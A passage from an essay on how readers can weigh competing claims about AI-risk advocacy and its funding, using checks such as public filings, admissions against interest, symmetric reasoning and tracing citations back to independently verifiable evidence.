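Transformer's tracker uses Federal Election Commission filings, so anyone can verify its figures, whatever they think of its funder. A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the author's own side. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, which is more persuasive coming from him than from Sacks.

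Another test is to apply the same argument to the other side. If common donors and well-timed posts prove that AI safety groups are running a secret campaign, similar evidence proves the same about their opponents. A reader who accepts Wang's inferences but rejects Johnston's, or the reverse, needs a reason beyond preferring one side.

It can be harder to find independent experts on the danger itself. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a Talking Points Memo writer describes reading a RAND report on existential risk in October 2026. The writer thought its recommendations sensible, but its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and the institutes around them, whose judgement the writer did not trust. Ten papers that rely on the same estimate still provide only one estimate, even if different institutes published them.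 A reader can learn more by following the footnotes back to something outsiders can check, such as an experiment that other researchers have repeated.
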